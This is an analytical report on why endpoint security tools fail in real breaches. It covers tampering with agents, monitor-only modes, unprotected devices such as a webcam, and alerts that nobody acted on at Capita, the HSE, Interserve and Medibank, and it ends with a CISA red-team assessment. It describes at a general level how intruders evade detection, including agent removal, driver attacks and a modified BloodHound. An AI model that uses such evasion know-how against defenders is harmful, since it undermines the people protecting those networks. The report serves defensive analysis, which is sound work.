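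Counts of unprotected machines are also hard to interpret because an intruder may remove the security agent during the attack. An audit the day before may correctly show full coverage, even if an investigator finds servers with no agent the day after. To tell whether an intruder removed the agent or nobody ever installed it, the investigator needs records from before the attack, which the intruder may have deleted. This could be one reason Talos couldn't classify 17% of its cases. Some machines counted as "absent" may belong under "disabled" instead.

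### Tamper protection and alerts on silent agents

Vendors' main defence against this is tamper protection, which blocks attempts from the machine itself to stop, uninstall or reconfigure the agent, even by an administrator. The owner has to make such changes through the vendor's central console or with a separate password or code, so controlling the machine is no longer enough to control the agent. The password that Talos found missing on some agents is a simple form of this protection.

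An intruder can get around tamper protection by signing in to the central console as an administrator and sending the agent commands that look legitimate. Some intruders attack the agent through a flawed driver, which is software that runs in the core of the operating system and can override ordinary programs. Tamper protection also doesn't help when the owner set up a broad exclusion years ago, because the intruder doesn't have to change anything.

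Sophos argued in 2023 that most intruders attacked through drivers only as a fourth or fifth choice, after easier methods had failed. If so, tamper protection is useful even though skilled intruders can beat it, because it forces the rest to use a harder and noisier method, and some will move on to an easier victim. This argument depends on intruders having limited skill or patience, so it may apply less well to AI models, which can keep trying different methods with little effort.

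The other countermeasure is to treat a loss of contact with an agent as a warning. An agent that detects tampering may send an alert before it stops. If it doesn't, the console can detect that its regular messages are missing. Sophos advises defenders to investigate whenever a telemetry signal stops, and Talos suggests they test whether their EDR tool raises an alert when somebody disables its agent.

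A security agent that stops reporting is a much better sign of tampering on a server than on a laptop. If a company has 1,000 laptops and a tenth of them are off or out of reach one evening, the console shows 100 silent agents, and one that an intruder has disabled looks like the others. If the company also has 50 servers that run all night, a single silent one stands out. The company could reasonably wake an analyst for a silent server but wait until morning for a laptop, unless many laptops go silent at once.

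An alert about tampering only helps if someone responds to it. At the unmonitored organisation in Sophos' Cuba comparison, the tools flagged two attempts to disable protection, and nobody followed up on either one.

### Do the countermeasures work?

There is little direct evidence that tamper protection works. The agent that blocked the Cuba group's driver is a single case that Sophos chose. Talos' complaint about missing passwords suggests that some removals would have failed if the owner had set a password. To know how many, Talos would have to compare attempts against agents with and without one.

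There is more evidence for responding quickly. Cisco Talos' *Stopping ransomware before it starts* covers incidents from January 2023 to June 2025 in which intruders seemed to be preparing a ransomware attack but never encrypted the whole organisation. Talos judged what had stopped each one. In almost a third, the security team acted within two hours of an alert and isolated the threat. In about another third, the victim called in Talos within a day or two of the first sign of the intruder. Warnings from the US government or an IT supplier accounted for almost 15%, and tools that blocked or quarantined the malicious programs for just over 10%.

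Tight restrictions on accounts and systems stopped the remaining 9%. In one case, intruders took over a software application's account, but the account lacked the rights to reach key systems such as the domain controllers. Such restrictions should also make tampering harder, since intruders who can't obtain administrator rights will usually struggle to remove a security agent.

When customers waited to call, Talos often found that the intruders had disabled EDR and other security tools and damaged backups. The link is plausible because delay gives intruders time to do this. But the study includes only attacks that ended before encryption, so it shows how often Talos credited a fast response for stopping them. To measure how often a fast response works, Talos would also have to count organisations that reacted within two hours and suffered ransomware anyway. Some of the intruders may also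 have been brokers who only meant to sell their access, and Talos has a commercial interest in finding that calling it early helps.

Microsoft describes a February 2025 ransomware attack on a global shipping company whose defences were still running when the encryption began. They disrupted the attack 14 minutes after first observing it, and stopped the encryption 68 seconds after it started. If the intruders had disabled the defences in those 14 minutes, the encryption could have gone much further.

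Microsoft also credits EDR with slowing the growth in attacks that reach the encryption stage. The number of these attacks grew by 7% in 2024–2025, compared with 102% the year before. But other things had changed too. Police had disrupted two of the largest ransomware groups, ALPHV in late 2023 and LockBit in early 2024. According to Talos, LockBit's posts about victims fell from 926 to 783 in a year, and ALPHV dropped from second place among ransomware groups to 22nd. Many attackers had also shifted to stealing data, which they can do without encrypting anything.

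Security vendors could test tamper protection much more directly. Their consoles can record which customers have it switched on and when each agent stops reporting, so a vendor could compare how often intruders succeed in removing agents with and without it. Customers who switch it on are probably more careful in other ways too, so the fairest comparison would come from a vendor that turned it on by default for some customers before others. The timing would then depend less on how careful each customer was.

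## Breaches where tools were in monitor mode or missing from some machines

Some security tools block nothing until their owner turns blocking on. Rapid7, a US security company, sells an add-on to its endpoint agent that recognises ransomware by its behaviour. According to Rapid7's *Getting Started with Ransomware Prevention*, the add-on starts in detect-only mode, and customers should keep it there during the initial rollout while they read the alerts and set exclusions for any legitimate programs that trigger them. They should switch to blocking only after setting those exclusions.

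A single setting controls the mode for the whole organisation. Customers also choose how the tool responds on each group of machines, and one option is "Block", but detect-only mode overrides that choice. An administrator who looks only at the server group's settings could therefore see "Block" and wrongly believe that the tool would stop an attack there.

Rapid7 sets no fixed length for the trial, because it depends on how many systems, applications and teams a customer has. It also leaves tamper protection until just before the switch to blocking. A customer who stops partway through the setup could end up with an agent that neither blocks attacks nor resists removal.

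### Why owners put off blocking

A tool that blocks will sometimes block the wrong thing. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 computers that each start 500 programs a day, and its tool wrongly flags one legitimate start in a million. In block mode, it would stop a legitimate program about once a day, and sooner or later it would stop the one that sends blood results to the wards. In detect-only mode, the program would still run, and an analyst would spend a few minutes checking the alert. After a month, the hospital would have about 30 false alarms to review. If most of them came from the same in-house software, a few exclusions would prevent most future ones.

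Exclusions are risky because attackers look for ones that are too broad. But a blocking tool with a few narrow exclusions still protects far more than one that blocks nothing.

IT managers also have an incentive to delay turning on blocking. If blocking caused ten interruptions a year at €2,000 each, and lowered the yearly chance of a €5 million breach by one percentage point, it would cost €20,000 a year and save €50,000 on average. But in 99 years out of 100, the manager who turned it on would see only the interruptions. A cautious manager might turn on blocking for laptops but leave the servers, which intruders most want to reach, in detect-only mode, because a false block on a server can interrupt hundreds of people.

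A tool can also be in a non-blocking mode because the owner has two products. Microsoft Defender Antivirus can run in passive mode beside another company's antivirus. According to Microsoft, Defender in this mode doesn't scan files as programs open them, block dangerous network connections or enforce the owner's own list of forbidden files and addresses. It also doesn't apply its "attack surface reduction" rules, which include the optional rule that stopped all 15 LSASS thefts in Microsoft's in-house test.

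Microsoft expects the other antivirus to provide equivalent protection while Defender is passive. Passive mode becomes a failure if that product is weak or has stopped working and Defender stays passive. The "EDR in block mode" setting restores some protection by removing malicious files that Defender's EDR component detects. However, it acts after the intruder's program has begun malicious activity, requires a particular licence and applies any exclusions set for Defender Antivirus.

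Administrators can find it hard to tell whether a security tool will block an attack or only detect it. In a Microsoft forum thread, *Defender on Windows server only detects* (2025), an administrator asked why Defender, the only antivirus on a server, had detected suspicious activity without blocking it. Another user suggested EDR in block mode, but the administrator had read in Microsoft's guidance that this was unnecessary when Defender was the main antivirus. A single thread is weak evidence, but this administrator couldn't easily explain the problem even after noticing it.

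### Ireland's Health Service Executive

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services, with about 130,000 staff, 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 devices. In May 2021, criminals encrypted much of its network with Conti ransomware. The HSE's board commissioned an independent review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which describes the attack in detail and reports that a security tool was in monitor mode.

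The tool was an antivirus program. PwC found that the HSE relied on this one product and lacked the modern tools needed to detect and prevent ransomware. In its finding on the antivirus, PwC lists the monitor-only setting but doesn't give a reason for it.

On 18 March 2021, an HSE employee opened a malicious Excel file attached to an email. Five days later, the intruder set up a way to keep access to that workstation even if it restarted. On 31 March, the antivirus detected Cobalt Strike, which lets an intruder control machines remotely, and Mimikatz, which can steal passwords from the memory of the LSASS process, on the same workstation. Ransomware groups often use these tools. The antivirus let both run because it was in monitor mode.

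The workstation's antivirus software was using signatures (descriptions of known malicious files) that were more than a year out of date. It still recognised both tools, so monitor mode was a bigger problem that day than the old signatures.

Investigators found no significant activity by the intruder for the next five weeks. On 7 May, the intruder broke into HSE servers and began using accounts with high-level administrator rights. The antivirus detected Cobalt Strike on six servers that day and on several more in the days after. The HSE had set the antivirus on its servers only to monitor, so again it didn't block anything.

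HSE staff didn't notice these alerts until an outside security supplier emailed them on 12 May about two of the servers. They ran the full scans the supplier asked for. The next day, the supplier wrote again that threats on at least 16 systems had gone unhandled since 7 May, and the HSE's security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. Nobody declared a security incident or called in the response service the HSE already had under contract. PwC blames a lack of expertise and the lack of any process for handling such alerts.

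On the evening of 12 May, the HSE also received a warning from one of its hospitals, which PwC calls Hospital A. The hospital reported that its network had been broken into and that the attack seemed to come from the HSE. HSE staff investigated and wrongly concluded that the threat was coming from Hospital A to the HSE. They didn't connect the hospital's report with the supplier's emails.

The intruder launched the ransomware at about 01:00 on 14 May. According to HSE managers, it encrypted 80% of the IT environment. The HSE switched off all its systems to contain the attack, and 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services that morning. The attackers released a decryption key on 20 May, but it took the HSE until 21 September to restore 1,075 of its 1,087 applications.

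Several other weaknesses helped the intruder. The antivirus wasn't on every machine, and nobody monitored it around the clock. The HSE had the equivalent of about 15 full-time staff in security roles, including two students, and it had no SOC. The national health network had few internal barriers, so an intruder in one organisation could reach many others. The HSE had high-risk gaps in 25 of the 28 controls that PwC considers most effective against this kind of ransomware attack.

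The HSE didn't keep logs centrally either, and the ransomware encrypted the server that collected the antivirus alerts, so investigators couldn't tell which detections had reached the central console before the attack.

### What blocking would have stopped in Ireland

If the antivirus had been in block mode on 31 March, it would presumably have stopped Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz on one workstation, more than six weeks before the ransomware attack. The intruder might then have moved on to another victim, but they had already had lasting access to the workstation for eight days and could have returned with versions of the tools that the outdated antivirus didn't recognise. To end the intrusion reliably, somebody would have had to read the alert and clean the machine.

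If the antivirus on the servers had been blocking from 7 May, it would have hindered the intruder more, since Cobalt Strike was running on several of them. But by then the intruder also had powerful administrator accounts and could have tried to remove the antivirus.

Several organisations faced the same attack in the same week, which allows a rough comparison.

| Organisation | What its tools did | What its people did | Outcome |
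|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Antivirus detected Cobalt Strike on servers but only monitored | Ran scans and asked for restarts | Widespread encryption |
| Hospital C | Antivirus detected Cobalt Strike on two systems but failed to quarantine it | Asked a supplier, who said the risk was low | Encryption |
| Hospital A | Antivirus deleted malware on several systems | Called in a response firm, reset 4,500 passwords and changed firewall settings | No ransomware deployed |
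| Department of Health | Newly installed EDR blocked the ransomware on most systems | Acted on a supplier's warning and called in a response firm | Little encryption |

At Hospital A, the antivirus deleted the malware on 11 May. This slowed the intruder, but they were still browsing folders on the hospital's systems the next day. Hospital C didn't investigate because its supplier believed the antivirus had removed the threat.

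The Department of Health provides the best evidence for blocking. It installed EDR on most of its systems on 13 May, and when the ransomware ran, the new tool stopped it across the vast majority of the department's infrastructure. However, PwC did not investigate that attack and learned part of what happened from an interview with Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. The department also had specialists at work by then, so the tool was not its only protection.

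PwC judges that the HSE would probably have avoided widespread encryption if it had acted on alerts as Hospital A and the department did. This doesn't show that a change of mode would have been enough. The comparison with the department also supports the claim that a modern EDR tool in block mode on the HSE's servers would probably have prevented much of the encryption. There is much less support for saying the same of the HSE's existing antivirus, because nobody knows whether it would have recognised Conti.

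A tool that blocked the ransomware at 01:00 on 14 May would have kept the hospitals' computers running, but it would have been too late to protect the data already stolen. The intruder was opening and copying files on 12 and 13 May, and some of the stolen health service data later appeared online.

### One machine in a hundred

The HSE's antivirus was missing from some machines, but much smaller gaps can help an intruder too. Simkunaite and Junghae report that in October 2023, criminals were trying for a second time to encrypt the network of the company with EDR on 99% of its machines. The intruder used a machine without EDR as a base for attack software and for planning a route through the network. Simkunaite and Junghae write that removing the antivirus built into Windows is trivial on such a machine.

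S-RM stopped this attack before the encryption, after noticing a suspicious account signing in to machines that did have the tool. The gap in coverage let the intruder back in unseen, but the defenders could still detect the intruder because somebody was watching the agents on the other machines.

Gaps of this size are hard to avoid. If each of a company's 200 machines independently has a 1% chance of lacking an agent, the chance of at least one gap is

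1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

On average, two machines would lack an agent. To cut the chance of any gap to 5%, the company would need a failure rate of about 0.026% per machine, or roughly one in 3,900. Because real gaps cluster, a company is more likely to have none than these figures imply, but the gaps that do occur are larger.

The 87% is the chance that a gap exists, and an intruder may not find it. If an intruder moves between machines at random and each machine has a 1% chance of being unprotected, the intruder would meet at least one unprotected machine in about 10% of intrusions that reach ten machines and 39% of those that reach 50. In the HSE attack, the intruder broke into 180 systems across eight organisations. Even with 99% coverage, the chance that at least one of 180 systems was unprotected would be about 84%.

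But intruders can scan the network for devices that are unlikely to run an agent instead of moving at random, so these figures understate the danger of even a single gap. Other gaps add to the count without helping an intruder much, such as one on a spare laptop that can't reach the file servers.

### Ransomware from a webcam

Akira, the ransomware group responsible for 15% of the incidents S-RM handled in 2024, found such a device by scanning. S-RM's *Camera off* (2025) describes the attack, on an organisation that had EDR on its network. The group came in through a remote access service, installed AnyDesk, a legitimate remote-control program, to keep its access, and copied data out. It then moved to a Windows server and placed the ransomware on it in a password-protected zip file. The EDR tool quarantined the file before the group could open it.

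The intruders had earlier scanned the network and found several other connected devices, including webcams and a fingerprint scanner. They chose a webcam with serious security flaws that let them run commands on it. It ran a small version of Linux, and Akira already had ransomware for Linux. The webcam also had no EDR agent and probably too little storage for one.

The intruders used the webcam to encrypt files across the network over an ordinary file-sharing connection. This is the remote ransomware that Sophos warns about, run from a camera instead of an unprotected computer. The security team might have noticed the unusual amount of file traffic from the webcam, but nobody was monitoring the device.

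The tool blocked the ransomware once, which did not stop the attack but forced the intruders to change their plan and gave the defenders a little time. If somebody had seen the quarantine alert and immediately cut off the intruders' access, the second attempt might have failed. S-RM recommends keeping such devices on a separate part of the network, which would have worked even if nobody was monitoring alerts. Neither measure would have recovered the data the intruders had already taken.

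The organisation could have lost its files this way even with an agent on every computer. S-RM says it found EDR in place "to some extent" in 40% of its 2024 incidents, but doesn't say how many of those victims had devices like this one.

### Two government breaches in the United States

A security tool also blocked part of a 2025 ransomware attack on the state of Nevada without ending it. The Record, citing the state's own account, reports that an employee downloaded a system administration tool on 14 May from a fake website that the attacker had promoted through Google ads. The download contained malware that installed a hidden backdoor. On 26 June, 43 days later, Symantec Endpoint Protection quarantined the tool, but the backdoor stayed active.

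By then, quarantining the original download was too late to remove the intruder's access. Blocking the tool on 14 May, before it installed anything, could have prevented this route into the network. The case therefore supports early blocking, but not the broader claim that quarantining something ends an intrusion. It also adds to the doubt about the HSE's workstation, where the intruder had lasting access before the antivirus detected anything.

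The Nevada Governor's Office's *Nevada Completes 28-Day Recovery from Statewide Cyber Incident* lists a unified EDR system and a centrally managed SOC among the state's next steps. The plan for unified EDR suggests that protection had varied between parts of the state government, but it doesn't prove that a missing EDR agent contributed to the breach.

The July 2024 intrusion into a US federal agency's mapping server involved both an unread alert and a coverage gap. On the mapping server, the agency's EDR tool detected Stowaway, a program that relays an intruder's traffic through other machines. According to Security Affairs' *How threat actors breached a U.S. federal civilian agency*, the intruders used Stowaway to pass traffic through the agency's unprotected web server and reach internal systems closed to the internet.

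An agent on the web server might well have detected Stowaway, since the same tool had detected it elsewhere. But if the agent had only raised an alert, the agency would probably have left that alert unread too. An agent that blocked Stowaway could have cut off this route, although the intruders might have found another. CISA instead emphasised that the agency had been slow to fix known vulnerabilities, had not tested its response plan and did not review EDR alerts continuously. Fixing the mapping server's vulnerability in time would have closed the original way in, whatever the state of the agents.

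### Mechanisms and frequencies

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a method of attack works. The Akira attack proves that attackers can encrypt a company's files using a device as simple as a webcam. But S-RM wrote about the webcam because it was novel, so its article gives no reason to think that such attacks are common.

The same applies to monitor mode at the HSE. Rapid7's default is slightly better evidence of how common detect-only mode is, because every new customer who follows the guide spends some time in it. The share of customers in that mode at any moment depends on how long they stay in it. If each customer used the product for three years and spent one month in detect-only mode, the share would be about 3%. If one in five never switched out of it and the rest still switched after a month, the share would be about 22%.

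Published cases, like the caseloads, make blocking look less effective than it is because they leave out many successes. Organizations don't commission long reviews when a tool simply deletes a malicious file. The Department of Health's success is public largely because the HSE's systems failed on the same night. Intruders got around blocking in Nevada and in the webcam attack, but that doesn't mean blocking usually fails.

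One real breach is enough to justify including in a cyber range an unprotected webcam or a server whose security tool is in monitor mode. Deciding how many test networks should have these conditions requires data on how common they are in real networks.

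## Breaches where alerts were raised and nobody acted in time

Some victims had a tool that detected the intruder early, but still lost their data because nobody acted on the alert in time. The best evidence on these breaches comes from regulators, who can compel a company to hand over logs, contracts and internal reports. They can therefore often establish when an alert appeared and when somebody responded. Like other published cases, the regulators' cases leave out alerts that analysts handled in time or ignored without consequence.

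### Fifty-eight hours at Capita

Capita, a British outsourcing company with about 34,500 employees, administers pensions and provides other services. In October 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined it £14 million over a ransomware attack in March 2023. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives the timeline below.

| Time | Event | Time since the alert |
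|---|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | An employee unknowingly downloads a malicious file | |
| 22 March, 08:00 | The EDR tool raises a "P2" (high) alert, the second of four priority levels | 0 |
| 22 March, about 08:50 | An automatic message warns the SOC of a missed response target | 50 minutes |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The intruder signs in with a domain administrator's account | 4 hours 21 minutes |
| 23 March, 13:06 | The EDR tool detects malware decrypting passwords saved in the device's browsers | 29 hours |
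| 24 March, 18:07 | The SOC isolates the device | 58 hours |
| 28 March | Capita takes three other devices offline after noticing suspicious activity | 6 days |
| 29 March, 17:26 | The intruder starts copying data out | 7 days |
| 31 March, 00:22 | The intruder starts deploying ransomware | almost 9 days |

The intruder took about 975 gigabytes, including personal data on 6.66 million people. The alert appeared on a Wednesday morning and the SOC acted that Friday evening, so a lack of weekend cover can't explain the delay.

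Capita disputed that it had been idle for 58 hours. It told the ICO that its EDR tool had stopped the malicious process at once, and that the SOC had raised a ticket because it couldn't take the laptop off the network itself. The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), a public summary, accepts that some automated action followed immediately. The ICO was more sceptical in its full decision, because Capita hadn't mentioned this in its earlier answers. The process still ran long enough to download two more malicious programs, Qakbot and Cobalt Strike. The vendor advertised that analysts could quarantine a machine with one click, so the ICO concluded that Capita could have dealt with the attack using its existing EDR tool, if it had configured it properly and responded promptly.

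According to the ICO, isolating the laptop within an hour, or at the very least within four, would probably have contained the intruder and prevented the data theft. The one-hour claim is safer, because the intruder first used the administrator's account after four hours and 21 minutes and must have obtained its credentials some time before that. Isolating a laptop doesn't cancel stolen credentials, so an intruder who already had them and a second way into the network could have carried on.

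Capita also had later chances to act, because almost five days passed after the laptop was isolated before the data theft began. Its written procedure for this kind of alert required analysts to find out how far the attack had spread, but the ICO couldn't establish whether anybody had checked the rest of the network. On 28 March an antivirus scan of the laptop found nothing, and Capita reconnected it. Suspicious activity appeared on the three other devices the same day.

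### One analyst per shift

Capita said the delay happened because its SOC had been dealing with far more alerts than normal. The ICO checked this against Capita's records. In the three weeks before the attack, the company did receive about 22% more alerts per day than its average, and twice as many P2 alerts. But its target was to respond to 95% of P2 alerts within an hour, and it had managed less than 30% in every month since November 2022. The worst month was January 2023, at 19%, when the SOC had fewer alerts than in March. There were also no open P1 alerts on the morning of 22 March that could have drawn analysts away.

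Capita also argued that the one-hour target was internal and deliberately set high. The ICO compared it with the targets of 16 other SOC services on the UK government's online marketplace. For similar alerts, these ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour.

These monthly figures are unusually useful because they show how often a SOC was late, not just that it was late once. An intruder who triggered a P2 alert at Capita that winter had roughly a three in four chance of getting more than an hour's head start. However, the figures cover one company with a poorly staffed SOC, and similar data from companies that never had a serious breach would probably show faster responses.

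Capita often had one analyst per shift, while the ICO considered three typical for an organisation of its size. The ICO cites studies suggesting that a SOC with about 200 alerts a day needs three to five analysts per shift. At that volume, one analyst on duty around the clock has about seven minutes per alert, compared with 22 minutes for three analysts and 36 for five. The ICO withheld Capita's alert counts from the published decision, so outsiders can't do this calculation for Capita.

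A long queue alone doesn't easily explain a wait of 58 hours. If every waiting alert had a 25% chance of getting a response in the next hour, however long it had already waited, a quarter would get a response within the first hour, about as many as at Capita, but only one in 18 million would wait 58 hours. Real queues are messier, but this suggests that analysts were no longer seeing the alert. That can happen when analysts who never catch up take the newest alerts first, because an alert that nobody opens on the first day may then stay unopened. Capita's account fits this. It told the ICO that it had escalated the alert on 24 March because it had further detected somebody stealing passwords.

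Senior managers knew that the SOC was struggling. They received a proposal for improvements in September 2022 and approved it in January 2023, two months before the attack. A later review found that shifts often had only one analyst until November 2023.

### A removed file taken for a solved problem

At Interserve, a British construction group, the security tool reported to staff that it had dealt with the malware. The ICO found that the group's parent company had primary responsibility for data security, and fined it £4.4 million in October 2022. The account below is from the ICO's *Monetary Penalty Notice*.

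On 1 April 2020, an Interserve employee working from home opened a phishing email that a colleague had forwarded, and installed malware. The endpoint protection tool removed some of the files and reported that the removal had succeeded. The information security team didn't investigate, and Interserve later said this was because of the tool's report. The intruder still had access to the workstation, and had taken over a server by 3 April.

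On 1 and 2 May the attackers broke into 283 systems and 16 accounts, and used one of the accounts to uninstall the antivirus software. They also encrypted four staff databases with personal data on up to 113,000 people. Interserve found out on 2 May, 31 days after the tool's first report, when somebody doing routine maintenance came across a message from the attackers.

The ICO's *Biggest cyber risk is complacency, not hackers* (2022) adds that the antivirus sent an alert when it quarantined the malware. Neither document gives the alert's priority, but tools often assign a low priority to alerts about successful removals because no further action seems necessary.

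A report of a successful removal covers only the files the tool recognised, so the same email may have installed something else. The report does show that somebody ran malware on that machine, which is a good reason to look further. Hospital C's supplier in Ireland made the same mistake, and the backdoor in Nevada also remained after a quarantine.

Checking every such report is practical if there aren't too many. Suppose a company gets 100 reports of successful removal a year, five of them are wrong, and an analyst needs two hours to check each one. Checking all 100 would take 200 hours, or about five weeks of one person's work, and would find five intruders. An analyst who trusted the reports would be right 95% of the time but would miss all five intruders.

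The missed investigation was one of seven failings the ICO identified. Interserve also ran 40 servers on outdated versions of Windows, for example, and had more than 280 users with domain administrator rights, some of whom could uninstall the antivirus. The ICO accepted that no single failing had necessarily caused the breach. An investigation on 1 April would probably have found the intruder on one workstation, but the evidence is weaker than in Capita's case because the ICO didn't describe what an investigator would have seen that day.

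Interserve found no evidence that the intruder had copied data out. The ICO said this was still possible, partly because Interserve hadn't been logging endpoint activity or filtering firewall traffic in a way that would have revealed it.

### Alerts that an outside provider reviewed

R.R. Donnelley, an American marketing and business communications company, had hired a security provider to review its alerts. The company's detection system began raising alerts about possible malware on 29 November 2021. According to a case summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2024), the company's own security staff could see these alerts, but the provider reviewed them first. The provider forwarded only some of them to the company and noted signs of similar activity on several computers.

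The alerts at R.R. Donnelley went on for about four weeks, according to JD Supra's *The SEC's Regulation of Cybersecurity*, and the intrusion became a ransomware attack that the company disclosed in late December. In June 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, settled with R.R. Donnelley for $2.125 million. The SEC said the company had inadequate controls for reporting security incidents to management and for protecting its assets. No court has tested these findings because the company settled.

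A second set of reviewers can make a missed alert more or less likely. Suppose the provider and the customer each independently recognise 60% of real attacks. If both read every alert and either can act, they miss an attack only when both overlook it, so they catch 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If the customer reads only what the provider passes on, both must recognise the attack, so they catch 0.6², or 36%. R.R. Donnelley seems to have been nearer the second case, even though its staff had access to all the alerts.

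A similar arrangement is at issue in a case that a regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), has brought against Medibank, a health insurer. The following account comes from the OAIC's *Concise Statement* (2024), filed with the Federal Court, and no court has yet accepted its allegations. In August 2022, malware stole a Medibank administrator's password from the home computer of a contractor's employee. Around 23 August, an intruder used the password to sign in to Medibank's remote access service, which didn't require a second proof of identity.

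On about 24 and 25 August, Medibank's EDR tool sent several alerts to the IT security team's email address. The OAIC alleges that neither Medibank nor its service provider properly assessed them or passed them on. The published document doesn't give their priority. Over the next seven weeks, the intruder took about 520 gigabytes of data, including health claims, and the EDR tool raised further alerts that were allegedly handled the same way. Medibank's team acted on a high-severity alert on 11 October, about 48 days after the first ones, and called in a response firm that day. Medibank didn't realise that customer data had been taken until at least 16 October, when an analyst at the response firm noticed that suspiciously large amounts of data had left the network.

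A shared email inbox is a poor place for urgent alerts because no particular person has to take responsibility for them. The OAIC argues that Medibank should have assigned someone to do a first review of every EDR alert, set written rules for when to escalate one, and regularly checked the reviewers' work. It also argues that contracts with outside suppliers should state clearly who is responsible for what. Even with a clear contract, a provider may be unable to isolate a machine itself, so its analysts can only phone the customer and rely on someone there to act.

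The OAIC filed its case against Medibank in June 2024, and legal and regulatory proceedings over the breach were still under way in August 2026. A separate class action by affected customers is set for trial in October 2027, and the judge expects the trial to last at least four weeks (Maguire, 2026, *Medibank data-breach trial in Australia set for October 2027*).

### Real alerts among false ones

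Most alerts in most SOCs are false alarms or concern harmless activity, because real intrusions are rare. A SOC with 200 alerts a day gets 73,000 a year. If one real intrusion a year causes ten of them, one alert in 7,300 comes from a real intrusion. An analyst who closed every alert unread would be right more than 99.9% of the time, and on most days would see no sign that this was a mistake.

Priority levels are meant to separate out the few alerts that need a quick response, but they work only if the SOC has time for those alerts. Capita missed its targets at every priority level throughout the six months before and the six months after the attack. When analysts can't get through even the high-priority alerts, the priority level doesn't help them choose which of those to open first.

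A SOC can also reduce false alarms by adjusting the rules that trigger them. The ICO cites an industry standard under which larger organisations should do this at least once a month, and found it unclear whether Capita had. Like an exclusion, each adjustment can hide a real attack. For example, if a team suppresses alerts about an administration program because its own staff use it every day, it won't be alerted when an intruder uses the same program.

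None of the four cases proves that staff missed the real alerts because there were too many false ones. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *SEC Charges R.R. Donnelley for Ransomware Attack Response* reports that the company's systems issued a high volume of complex alerts each month. That volume makes the explanation plausible, but to confirm it, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts turned out to be false, and whether staff had opened the real one and misjudged it or never opened it. More analysts would help with unopened alerts, but misjudged ones call for better training or more detailed alerts. At Interserve, for instance, a larger team might still have believed the same report of a successful removal.

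### Hindsight

Investigators know which alert mattered, but the analyst on duty saw it among many others, and its details may have looked routine. The ICO stresses that Capita's alert was in plain English and contained phrases such as "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation". Those phrases would not have made the alert stand out if the tool also attached them to harmless activity every day, and the published decision doesn't give the share of P2 alerts that were false.

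The ICO's view that the alert should have been a P1 also relies partly on hindsight. The ICO argues that Qakbot and Cobalt Strike are well-known signs of a coming ransomware attack, but Capita said it hadn't connected the suspicious file with Qakbot when the alert appeared. In the ICO's timeline, the EDR tool identified Qakbot at 13:06 on the second day, more than 24 hours after the intruder had used the administrator's account. A P1 alert at that point would have come too late to prevent the use of that account, but still six days before the data theft.

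The strongest part of the ICO's decision doesn't depend on hindsight. The monthly response rates cover every P2 alert, real or false, and Capita's managers could have read them before the attack. The ICO checked these rates, the open P1 alerts and other SOCs' targets, so it judged how the SOC normally worked rather than how it handled the one alert that turned out to matter.

The ICO judged Interserve against the company's own rules, which required staff to look for the root cause of a security incident and return affected systems to a known safe state. Interserve had set these rules before anyone knew about the attack, which makes the criticism fairer. However, the ICO didn't discuss how many other successful removals the tool had reported, or how much work it would have taken to investigate them all.

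Two SEC commissioners criticised the American case for a different reason. According to JD Supra, they objected that the SEC had stretched a rule about accounting controls to cover cybersecurity. That objection concerns the SEC's powers and doesn't address whether the alerts should have stood out. In the Australian case, Medibank can still argue at trial that its staff couldn't have recognised the August alerts as the important ones.

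For ordinary laptops, hindsight is a weaker excuse than it first appears, because a defender can act without being sure. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *c* the cost of isolating a machine for nothing, and *L* the loss that isolation would prevent. Isolating the machine pays off on average if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*

When *p* is small, this is roughly *p* > *c*/*L*. Suppose that isolating the laptop needlessly costs £100 in lost work, and that isolating it in time would prevent a loss of £14 million, the size of Capita's fine. Isolating it is then worthwhile if even one alert in 140,000 is real. For a server that costs £50,000 to isolate, the threshold rises to about one in 280. These figures assume that isolation always prevents the loss, which is too optimistic. If it worked only one time in ten, the threshold for the laptop would still be one in 14,000.

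A company can reasonably let software isolate laptops automatically on high-priority alerts and have people decide about servers. Capita couldn't do this because its SOC had no way to isolate the laptop automatically.

### Organisations that miss one alert tend to miss the next

The intruders at Medibank and R.R. Donnelley set off alerts for weeks. If each alert had an independent chance of getting a response, that many alerts should have made discovery very likely. For example, with ten alerts and a 20% chance of a response to each, an intruder would go unnoticed only about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

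But alerts in one organisation go to the same inbox, provider or overworked analyst, so whatever caused the first failure is likely to cause the next. In an extreme case, one organisation in five responds to every alert and the other four respond to none. The average alert has a 20% chance of getting a response, but the intruder escapes notice in 80% of organisations, however many alerts are raised. Applying the average response rate to each alert separately can therefore make defenders look much stronger than they are.

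Real organisations fall somewhere between these extremes. At Capita, the SOC apparently acted on the first detection because of a second one. At the US federal agency that CISA investigated, the SOC missed the first alert but reacted to later ones. A later alert can make up for a missed one if it is more alarming or reaches somebody else, but by then the intruder may already have got what they wanted.

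## Authorised attacks on live organisations

In a red team assessment, an organisation lets skilled hackers break into its real network and tells only a few of its staff. The team's notes are a full record of the attack, which breach investigators rarely have.

In August 2026 CISA published an advisory on two such assessments, which it ran at the same time and with similar methods. The targets were a government services body and the water utility whose SOC isolated three workstations within 20 minutes. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that CISA runs these tests only for organisations that ask for them, and that it named neither target.

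### Two organisations attacked at once

At the government body, the team found a web application that still had its default passwords. The team used the application to send phishing emails from an internal address. The emails gave the team access to four workstations, where it ran BloodHound, a free program that maps Windows networks. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) adds that the team had modified BloodHound so that the endpoint software wouldn't recognise it.

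Two weak settings then gave the team control of the Windows domain. Any user could register new computer accounts, and the service that issues digital certificates let people request one in someone else's name. Windows accepts these certificates as proof of identity, so the team requested them for privileged accounts and signed in. The team reached three sensitive business systems using passwords and cloud keys that staff had stored unprotected.

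The team also took over a cloud application with access to employees' email and read the SOC's messages. Paganini writes that the team recorded keystrokes and took screenshots on the analysts' computers. The analysts had received low- and medium-severity alerts about the attack from the endpoint tools but hadn't responded.

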